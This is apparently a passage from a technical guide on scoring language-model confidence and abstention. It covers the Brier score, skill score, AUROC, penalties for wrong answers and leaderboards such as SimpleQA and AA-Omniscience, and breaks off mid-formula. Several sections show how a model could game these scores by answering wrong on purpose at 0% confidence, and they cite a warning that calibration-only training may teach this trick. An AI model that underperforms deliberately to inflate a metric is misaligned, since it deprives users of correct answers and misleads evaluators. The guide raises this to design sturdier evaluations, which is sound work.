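One of Hoessly's simulations shows that two different faults can produce the same Brier score. The true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.166. Adding 0.1 to every forecast raised the median to 0.176, and so did adding 0.1 to a random half or so of the forecasts and subtracting 0.1 from the rest. The increase is mostly calibration error in the first case and mostly lost resolution in the second, because the random errors nearly cancel at each level of confidence but give the same forecast to cases with different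 true probabilities.

Tests of language models show why resolution deserves its own column. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence, consensus in the model's behaviour and a signal from inside the model. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart, but behavioural consensus had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. (These pooled figures cover a different set of questions for each signal, so part of the gap may come from the questions.)

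In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), two methods that prompt a model for a score had calibration errors of only 0.018 and 0.006, because nearly all their scores were close to the average accuracy, like those of the model that always gives 70%. Some other methods had higher resolution, but their large calibration errors cancelled the benefit. Those methods may be the better starting point, because a curve fitted on labelled questions can remove much of the calibration error while keeping the resolution.

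### Bins and small samples

The split is exact only if all the answers in a group have the same confidence, so using bins can introduce a noticeable error. The ten-answer example in the previous section has a Brier score of 0.282. Grouped by exact confidence, it splits into 0.157 − 0.115 + 0.24 = 0.282. If the answers at 0.60 and 0.70 share a bin, the calibration error falls to 0.036 and the resolution to 0.015, and the parts add up to only 0.261.

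The mismatch is usually smaller in real tests. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports differences of 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidences in ten bins. For a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal states), the difference was at most 0.001, because the probe's scores varied less within each bin. Siegert's method removes the mismatch by calculating each part as a difference between actual scores, so the parts always add up to the Brier score.

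The calibration error and the resolution also depend on how the tester recalibrates. Siegert illustrates this with yearly forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the last, which had a Brier score of 0.139. Sorting the forecasts into five bins gave a calibration error of 0.022 and a resolution of 0.125. Fitting a smooth curve to them gave a calibration error of 0.010 and a resolution of 0.113. There were fewer than 30 forecasts, so some bins held only four or five, and the observed frequencies in those bins partly reflected luck.

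Small groups inflate the resolution by chance, just as they inflate the calibration error. With n answers in K groups and an accuracy of a, chance adds about K × a(1 − a)/n to the calibration error and nearly as much to the resolution. For 15 groups, 200 answers and an accuracy of 70%, that is about 0.016, more than a quarter of the resolution in the three-model example. The two effects nearly cancel in the total, so the Brier score is free of this bias and is more reliable than its parts on a small test.

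### What a low score can hide

Weather forecasters who predict the same events all have the same uncertainty term, as do language models that forecast a shared set of outcomes. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), for example, the term is 0.25 for every model because half the outcomes in the test set are positive. But when models answer questions in their own words, the labels depend on each model's answers. The model's accuracy then determines its uncertainty term, so it can lower its Brier score by being wrong more often.

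Suppose a model gets 5 of 100 questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 5%. Its Brier score is

0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475.

The model that is almost always wrong scores 0.0475, less than a third of the best score in the three-model example. A calibrated model that answers 95% of questions correctly and always gives 95% confidence gets the same score, so the Brier score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

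A model could do even better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Asked who received the Rosenblatt Award in 2010, it could answer "Napoleon" with a confidence of 0%. The label would be 0, so the score would also be 0, which is perfect. The proof above shows that the best confidence for a given answer is its true probability, but not that the best answer is the one most likely to be right. With that confidence, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p(1 − p), so an answer that is certainly wrong has a better expected score than one that is probably right.

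Damani and colleagues warn that models trained only to improve their calibration may learn this trick, and they add a reward for correct answers to prevent it. A model never trained on such a score hasn't been rewarded for the trick, but low accuracy can still affect its score in any test with very hard questions. A perfect score of 0 requires every probability to be exactly 0 or 1 and to match the outcome, so it more likely points to an error than to a perfect model, as Hoessly says of medical forecasts.

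Comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions can also mislead. Hoessly simulated forecasts of smoking and osteoporosis, based on a US health survey in which about 26% of people smoked and 7% had osteoporosis. Perfect forecasts of smoking had a median Brier score of 0.168. Forecasts of osteoporosis that were ten percentage points too high had a better median score, 0.064, because osteoporosis was easier to predict.

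### The skill score

One remedy is to compare the Brier score with what a constant confidence would have achieved. If a model gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy a, it would score a(1 − a). The *skill score* is

skill = 1 − Brier score / (a(1 − a)) = (resolution − calibration error) / uncertainty.

The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for a model that does no better than the best constant forecast, and negative for one that does worse. Brier's ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 and the best constant forecast scored 0.42, so their skill was 1 − 0.19/0.42 = 0.55. In the three-model example, the skill is 0 for the model that always gives 70%, 0.29 for the one with two levels and −0.30 for the one that always gives 95%. The skill is also 0 for the model with 5% accuracy, although its Brier score of 0.0475 looks impressive by itself.

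The comparison matters most when accuracy is very high or very low. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of new words, predicts an event that occurs in 90.2% of cases. A forecaster who always gives 90.2% scores 0.088, so a score of 0.08 would be only slightly better than no skill.

The skill score has weaknesses of its own:

- **It is not strictly proper.** Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores of this form are generally not proper, even if the underlying score is. A forecaster can therefore gain by hedging, though Murphy showed that the benefit becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.
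- **It is noisy on small tests.** The baseline uses the accuracy in the test itself, which no forecaster knows in advance. In one of Hoessly's simulations, with 300 cases and true risks spread evenly between 0% and 20%, perfect forecasts did worse than the baseline 6% of the time.
- **It doesn't make different question sets comparable.** Hoessly compared two simulated sets in which half the events happened. Forecasts with errors of up to 20 points scored 0.179 on one, a skill of 0.28. Perfect forecasts scored 0.200 on the other, a skill of only 0.20, because more of the true probabilities there were close to 50%.

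Deliberate errors can also raise the skill score. Suppose the model that always gives 70% answers "Napoleon" with 0% confidence to half of its 100 questions. It now gets 35 right instead of 70, but its Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.105 and its skill score rises from 0 to 0.54. The skill score would be undefined if every answer were wrong, but deliberate errors on half the questions are enough to make the model look skilled. Testers can detect this only by looking at accuracy, so reports should give accuracy next to every Brier or skill score.

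### AUROC

To compute AUROC, pair every right answer with every wrong one. A pair counts 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise, and AUROC is the average. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which gives the same number.)

The model with two levels of confidence has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one has 40%. Another 54 × 6 + 16 × 24 = 708 pairs are ties, which each count as half. The AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100 = 0.79. Both models with constant confidence have an AUROC of 0.50, because all their pairs are ties.

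AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the same model gave 99% instead of 90% and 98% instead of 40%, its AUROC would still be 0.79, but its Brier score would rise from 0.15 to 0.29. Damani and colleagues found a case like this when testing ways to get confidences from a model trained on questions about several paragraphs of text. Using the probabilities of the answer's tokens gave the highest AUROC of any method, 0.72, but nearly the worst Brier score, 0.36. Such confidences are good for choosing which answers to check first, but a user can't treat them as the chance that an answer is right.

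AUROC and resolution both measure separation, but resolution ignores its direction. Suppose the two-level model's confidence levels were swapped, so that it gave 40% to the 60 answers that are mostly right and 90% to the other 40 answers. Its resolution would still be 0.06, because the accuracy of the two groups would still differ by the same amount. Its AUROC would fall to 0.21, because the higher confidence would now go to the less accurate group. The calibration error would be 0.25 and the Brier score 0.40.

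AUROC can't reveal deliberate errors either. When the model that gave 70% for every answer starts deliberately answering half of the questions wrong, its AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.88, because it gives the planted errors lower confidence than its other answers.

### Yes-or-no outputs

Some tests compute a Brier score from outputs that aren't probabilities. If every confidence is 0 or 1, the squared difference is 0 when the confidence matches the label and 1 when it doesn't, so the Brier score equals the error rate. For example, if a program assigns a confidence of 1 to all 100 answers and 70 are right, the Brier score is 0.30.

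The same happens when a model judges statements as true or false without giving a probability. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) include one such method in *Truth in Contrast*. Its Brier score equals its ECE in each of the eight languages, and both are 0.3456 in English. The researchers warn that these figures are classification errors and not comparable measures of calibration.

A model that states nearly 100% every time produces almost the same result, even though the tester asked for a probability. Damani and colleagues trained one model only to give correct answers, and it got 63.0% right. Its Brier score and ECE were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. When a model's stated probabilities are all close to 100%, its Brier score is about 1 minus its accuracy, so reporting both gives no extra information.

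A reader who finds this pattern in a table should check where the confidences came from. The model may have given a confidence of 1 for every answer, or the test program may have filled in 1 wherever it couldn't read a confidence from the reply. In the second case, the score doesn't measure the model's calibration.

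## Scoring a model that may decline to answer

The Brier score requires an answer and a confidence for every question, but a model may reply "I don't know" instead. That is often the right reply when the model would otherwise be guessing. The test's scoring rules determine whether this reply helps or hurts the model's result.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

If a test measures accuracy over all questions, declining to answer scores 0, and a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average. Guessing therefore raises expected accuracy whenever p is above zero, even if the model picks a stranger's birthday at random.

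Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with the bare question and then with an instruction to always make a best guess:

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

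When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but it gives almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead, so its lower accuracy came from declining to answer, not from knowing less. The questions it declined were mostly ones it would have got wrong. Of the answers it chose to give, 43% were correct, but guessing on nearly all the remaining questions raised its accuracy by only 5.8 points and its rate of wrong answers by 55.9 points.

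Kalai and colleagues also checked ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. The credit is small, since WildBench's grading instructions assign 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors.

### The loophole in SimpleQA's F-score

SimpleQA's developers wanted a single number that would take wrong answers into account. Wei and colleagues used the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of two figures: accuracy over all questions, and accuracy over the questions the model attempted. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n declined questions,

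F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

The F-score gives a model some credit for declining to answer when it is unsure. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that gets 80% of the questions it attempts right reaches the same score with only 19% of all questions correct.

But the F-score still rewards many bad guesses. Call the denominator D. If the model guesses on a question it would have declined, n falls by 1 and either c or i rises by 1, so D rises by 1 whether the guess is right or wrong. A right guess also adds 2 to the numerator. If the guess has probability p of being right, the expected new score is (2c + 2p)/(D + 1), which is higher than 2c/D when

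p > c/D = F/2.

One more guess therefore raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. Wei and colleagues warn that the score encourages a model to guess when it is at least 50% sure, but 50% is the highest this threshold can be. Weaker models have lower thresholds, so they can gain from guesses that are less likely to be right. The threshold was 22.4% for o1-preview, whose F-score was 44.8%, and 4.1% for Claude 3 Haiku, whose F-score was 8.2%.

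Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of the questions right and 36.1% wrong, and declined 35.0%, for an F-score of 35.0%. If it had guessed on every question it declined and got a fifth of them right, its F-score would have risen to 35.9% and its share of wrong answers to 64.1%.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Wei and colleagues suggest a score without this loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

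p > L / (1 + L).

| Penalty L | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A penalty of 3 suits the user in the earlier example, who checks every answer with confidence below 0.75.

The same rule can be written with a reward for declining. Let t = L/(1 + L), and pay 1 for a correct answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering again pays when p > t, and the two scores always rank models in the same order. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) connects this scoring to a rule for rejecting uncertain cases that Chow published in 1970. On this scale, a model's advantage over one that declines every question is

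share of questions answered × (accuracy on those questions − t),

an identity that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses to interpret its results. The advantage is positive only if the model gets more than a share t of its attempts right.

The penalty can change the ranking completely. These are the scores per 100 questions for four of the models Wei and colleagues tested, calculated from their published rates:

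| Model | Correct | Wrong | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | −5.4 | −101.6 | −390.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | −22.6 | −144.2 | −509.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | −7.2 | −79.4 | −296.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | −13.6 | −52.2 | −168.0 |

At penalties of 3 and 9, the model with the fewest correct answers scores highest of the four, because it declined 75% of the questions. It would have scored even higher if it had declined all of them. A tester therefore has to choose a penalty that fits the intended use before seeing the results. The test also didn't tell these models that wrong answers would lose points.

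### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test scores wrong answers and refusals, an approach they call an *open rubric*. They tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The prompts expressed each penalty as the equivalent credit for declining to answer, so a penalty of 3 became 75% credit for declining.

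They also tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers the question twice and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one, and otherwise it declines. The table shows each model's average score per question without this check and then with it:

| Model | Unstated, penalty 0 | Unstated, penalty 1 | Stated, penalty 0 | Stated, penalty 1 |
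|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones. The wrong-answer rate, which is the difference between the first two columns, fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4. But the check also lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. From these figures, the check is worth using for any of the four models if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point.

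With an open rubric, the check raised every score at all four penalties, including zero. Declining has no benefit at zero, so the researchers changed the method there and had the model pick the better of two answers when they disagreed. The check that raised accuracy in this setting was therefore different from the one that lowered it in the other. The check also helped at an unstated penalty of 1, so penalizing errors is enough to make it worthwhile, even if the model doesn't know about the penalty.

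Stating the rule in the prompt separately affected the models' own decisions. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so it had been declining many questions it could answer.

The models declined more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

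Kalai and colleagues state several limits. They used default settings without tuning the models or adjusting for cost, so the experiment is not a controlled comparison between models. They chose the check for its simplicity. Real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that doesn't state the rule is closer to normal use. Grading every reply as correct, wrong or declined also provides no category for one that begins "I would guess".

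### Do models follow the threshold?

A model that declines more often under an open rubric may be responding to the mention of declining rather than to the size of the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested these two effects separately on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models decline slightly less often.

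Some individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should not answer it at 90%, unless the prompt has changed its estimate of how likely it is to be right. One model made this kind of reversal on up to 40% of the questions.

Software can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked the models to answer every question, took P(True) (the probability a model gives to its own answer being true), and fitted a curve from that probability to accuracy. Giving only the answers above the threshold produced these averages:

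| Threshold | Share of questions answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

The number of answers now necessarily falls as the threshold rises. At 50%, this method clearly beat the prompt with the "I abstain" line, under which the models answered only 7% of the questions. At 75%, its advantage was too small to be sure of. The method also depends on a well-fitted curve. When Moon fitted the curve on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure questions in PopQA, the method scored worse at 75% than declining every question would have.

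These were small models, and the frontier models in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues did respond to the penalty. Still, a tester who reports how often a model declines should report that rate at two or more thresholds, because one rate can't show whether the model is following the rule.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

The best-known leaderboard that penalizes wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The prompt tells the model that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer, but doesn't say how much worse a wrong answer is. A grader then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and a for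 the numbers of each,

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The index is a penalty score with L = 1, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets 0. At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest cutting the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the threshold to one in three. But for a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, getting no answers would have been better than using any of the other 33 models.

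The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one, which is very different from the share of all questions that it gets wrong:

| Invented model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 50% |
| Y | 20 | 30 | 50 | −10 | 37.5% |

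Model Y gives three times as many wrong answers as model X but has the lower hallucination rate, because that rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not answer correctly. The wrong-answer rate across all questions equals the hallucination rate multiplied by 1 minus the accuracy.

One advantage of leaving correct answers out of the hallucination rate is that the rate stays the same if the developers remove questions a model gets right, while the model's accuracy falls. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models' indexes fell as a result, so scores on the new version can't be compared with scores on the old one.

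Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* on both the index, with 67, and accuracy, with 79%. At launch, when the questions were easier, the best index was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus. Fable's index is 12 points below its accuracy because it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, or 12 of the 21 percentage points it doesn't answer correctly. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B is too small to store many facts, so it probably declines most of the questions.

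Which model scores highest also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable gets about 87% of its attempts right, which earns a positive score at a penalty of 3. At a penalty of 9, the same answers would score about −30, which is worse than declining every question. The model might decline more often, though, if the prompt stated that penalty.

Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the average index on the public questions was only 0.2 points lower than on the private ones. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, the public scores should have been higher.

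### Giving probability to "I don't know"

The scores so far use only the model's final reply. On a multiple-choice test, a tester can instead add "I don't know" as an option and read the probability of every option. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score for this case. If the model gives probability C to the correct option, W to all the wrong options together and K to "I don't know", the *distributional correctness score* is

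(C − W) × (1 − K).

Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 40%. One gives 59% to wrong options and 1% to "I don't know", so it scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19. The other gives 21% to wrong options and 39% to "I don't know", so it scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = +0.12. Both would be marked correct if scored on accuracy, since the correct option has the highest probability in each. Multiplying W, the probability on wrong options, by 3 gives the score a threshold of 75%, as a penalty of 3 for wrong answers would.

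Burns tested six small models on 12 benchmarks. On half of them, every model's average score was negative. The best was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%.

The score is deliberately not a proper scoring rule, and it rewards exaggeration. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about its preferred answer to a two-option question. If it reports 60% and 40%, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it reports 100%, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. When the model's chance of being right is below 50%, its best strategy is to put all its probability on "I don't know". A model that maximized this score would make good decisions at one threshold, but its probabilities would be useless to anyone with a different threshold.

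A user who must decide whether to check an answer needs to know how often answers like it are right. Calibrated probabilities give the user that information, although Burns argues that they are the wrong goal because a factual answer is either true or false.

### From thresholds to the Brier score

A single penalty tests a model at a single threshold. Averaging over all thresholds leads back to the Brier score.

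Pay 1 for a correct answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Suppose that software gives the model's answer whenever its confidence c is above t, and otherwise declines. For an answer with correctness label y, the payment is y at every threshold below c and t at every threshold above it. The average over all t from 0 to 1 is

∫ y dt, for t from 0 to c, + ∫ t dt, for t from c to 1 = cy + (1 − c²)/2.

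Since y is 0 or 1, y² = y, and the squared difference (c − y)² equals c² − 2cy + y. Substituting this in gives

average payment = (1 + y)/2 − (c − y)²/2.

At 70% confidence, a right answer averages 1 − 0.045 = 0.955 and a wrong one 0.5 − 0.245 = 0.255. Over a whole test,

mean payment = (1 + accuracy)/2 − (Brier score)/2.

The first term is the number of points the model would get if the software could identify which answers were right. The software would give every right answer, for 1 point, and decline every wrong one, for an average of ½ point. The second term is the loss from relying on the model's confidence instead, which matches the earlier result that half the Brier score is the average avoidable loss.

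A model that always declines earns ½ on average, so the gain from using a model at all is (accuracy − Brier score)/2. This fixes the main weakness of the Brier score, which can improve when a model gives more wrong answers:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Mean payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence on all | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.951 |
| 90% on 60 answers, 40% on 40 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.775 |
| 70% on all | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.745 |
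| 5% on all | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.501 |
| "Napoleon" at 0% on all | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

These are all calibrated models from the previous section, except that the last now deliberately answers every question wrong. Its Brier score is perfect, but it gets the same number of points as a model that never answers.

Like the Brier score, the formula gives every threshold equal weight. It also assumes that something applies the thresholds correctly, which the models themselves often fail to do.

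### Training on accuracy and the Brier score together

Damani and colleagues train a model with the reward y − (c − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the model's stated confidence, and (c − y)² is the Brier penalty. This reward is twice the average gain over declining, although they derived it differently.

They prove that this reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected penalty is p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, while one with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average.

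The logarithmic score can't replace the Brier score here. If an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, the average logarithmic penalty is 0.69, so the expected reward is 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19. A model would get a higher reward for an answer that was certain to be wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would often have to work with too little information. In a separate run, they trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems. They compared their reward with one for correctness alone:

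| Training and test questions | Reward | Accuracy | Brier score | Accuracy − Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| HotpotQA, HotpotQA | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| HotpotQA, six other sets | Correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| HotpotQA, six other sets | With Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Mathematics, mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.28 | 0.45 |
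| Mathematics, mathematics | With Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Mathematics, five other sets | Correctness | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics, five other sets | With Brier penalty | 50.9% | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The penalty greatly improved the Brier score and changed accuracy by at most about two points. On HotpotQA, the expected calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. A separate classifier trained to judge the answers did almost as well there, with a Brier score of 0.22, but worse on the six other sets, with a score of 0.27.

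The last column, accuracy minus the Brier score, is useful when the two measures disagree. In one variant, the researchers trained the model on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training it on mathematics. On the five other sets, this variant had a better Brier score than the version without the examples, 0.24 against 0.28, but its accuracy dropped to 43.8%. Its accuracy minus the Brier score was 0.20 against 0.23, so it was slightly worse overall.

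Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning. When the HotpotQA model had to state a confidence without first discussing its uncertainty, its Brier score was still 0.23. Asking the model trained only on correctness to discuss its uncertainty improved its score slightly, from 0.37 to 0.35.

The model remained somewhat overconfident. Its calibration error on the six other sets was still 0.21, and when it gave different answers to the same question, its confidences in those answers often added up to more than 1.

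Training a model to decide for itself whether to answer may be harder. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or decline at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training, it answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. But training the same model to state a confidence also failed, as in two of three runs it gave 29% for nearly every answer. The experiment therefore doesn't favour either approach.

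### Refusals in a Brier score

A tester who lets a model decline has to decide what the refusals do to its Brier score. Take the model with two levels of confidence, which gives 60 answers at 90% and 40 answers at 40% and has a Brier score of 0.15. Now suppose that it declines those 40 questions instead. Its knowledge hasn't changed, but its score depends on the rule:

| Treatment of the 40 refusals | Brier score |
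|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.090 |
| Count as wrong answers at 0% confidence | 0.054 |
| Replace with a random option out of four, at 25% | 0.129 |
| Give each one a confidence of 50% | 0.154 |

Evaluations usually leave out refusals, which favours models that decline hard questions. Two models' Brier scores are then averages over different questions, and the more cautious model has the easier set. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini got 43% of its attempts right when it could decline and 22% when it had to guess. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* avoids the problem of different question sets when comparing methods of obtaining confidence values, by scoring every method on the same answers before applying any threshold.

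Assigning a fixed confidence to refusals keeps every question in the score, but the result depends heavily on the confidence chosen. If each refusal counts as a wrong answer at 0% confidence, a model can get a perfect Brier score of 0 by declining every question. At 50%, each refusal scores 0.25, whether it is labelled right or wrong. A calibrated answer never has a worse expected score than that, so a calibrated model gains nothing by declining, though an overconfident one may. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count each refusal as a random option at 25% confidence, which has an expected score of 0.1875. A calibrated model can therefore slightly improve its expected score by declining when its chance of being right is between 25% and 75%. This method also requires a list of options, which questions like SimpleQA's don't have.

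The 0% rule does work for accuracy minus the Brier score, because a refusal adds 0 to both accuracy and the Brier score, and declining likewise adds nothing to the gain over a model that always declines. For the model above, the difference falls from 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 to 0.54 − 0.054 = 0.486. This is a real loss, because users with thresholds below 40% would have wanted those 40 answers.

**Separate reporting** gives the share of questions declined alongside the accuracy and Brier score on the rest, but doesn't combine them into a single ranking. The number of refusals also depends on the grader. In Moon's test without the "I abstain" line, the grader treated 20% of the replies as refusals, but over a third of those didn't decline in their first sentence. A program that looked only for an opening "I don't know" would have counted those replies as wrong answers.

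For a Brier score that covers every question, the tester can ask for a best guess and a confidence each time, as Wei and colleagues did, and apply the confidence thresholds afterwards. When Kalai and colleagues told models to guess, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and o4-mini 0.4%, so the rule for scoring refusals hardly affects the result. But telling a model to guess may change some of its answers, and it doesn't measure how the model behaves when it is free to decline. To measure that, the tester needs to run the questions again with an ordinary prompt and report the shares of correct, wrong and declined questions. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to do this even when the confidences are good: some users ignore low-confidence warnings, and a wrong answer at 5% confidence can do them harm that a refusal would have prevented.

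## Comparing models and reading recent results

One model can get a better Brier score than another because its answers and confidences are better, or because the test happens to include questions that suit it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The tester wants to know how the models would compare on that larger set, so a reported difference in scores needs an estimate of how far off it could be.

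### Score differences on the same questions

If two models answer the same questions, the tester can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question. Here are two invented models:

| Question | Model A | Score | Model B | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, right | 0.01 | 0.70, right | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.80, wrong | 0.64 | 0.60, wrong | 0.36 | +0.28 |
| 3 | 0.60, right | 0.16 | 0.50, right | 0.25 | −0.09 |
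| 4 | 0.90, wrong | 0.81 | 0.90, wrong | 0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90, right | 0.01 | 0.40, wrong | 0.16 | −0.15 |
| Average | | 0.326 | | 0.334 | −0.008 |

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured average and the average over all possible questions. For n questions it is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the per-question figures. The five differences have a standard deviation of 0.17, so the standard error of their average is 0.076. A tester who ignored the pairing and combined the two models' separate standard errors would get 0.21. Pairing gives a smaller standard error because the models tend to do badly on the same questions. Question 4, for example, raises both scores by the same amount, so its effect cancels out of the difference.

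With 200 questions and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the per-question score differences, the standard error is 0.2/√200 = 0.014, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.014 = 0.028 either side of the measured difference. A standard deviation of 0.2 is realistic for good models. The scores of the earlier model with two levels of confidence, 90% and 40%, have a standard deviation of 0.21, and the differences between two such models have the same standard deviation if their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Overconfident models have more variable scores. A model that gives every answer 95% and gets 70% right has a standard deviation of 0.41, which doubles the standard error.

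A *bootstrap* produces an interval by simulation. The program draws 200 questions at random from the 200, allowing repeats. It keeps both models' scores for each question drawn and computes the average difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for an ordinary average over many questions, because the formula works just as well. The bootstrap is more useful for AUROC and the skill score, which aren't averages of per-question scores. Bootstrapping the expected calibration error (ECE) needs more care, since each redrawn sample adds chance error to bins that already contain some.

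### Groups of similar questions

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about the same person or passage usually aren't. Let d_i be the score difference on question i and d̄ the average difference. Miller's standard error for grouped questions is

(1/n) √( Σ D_c² ),

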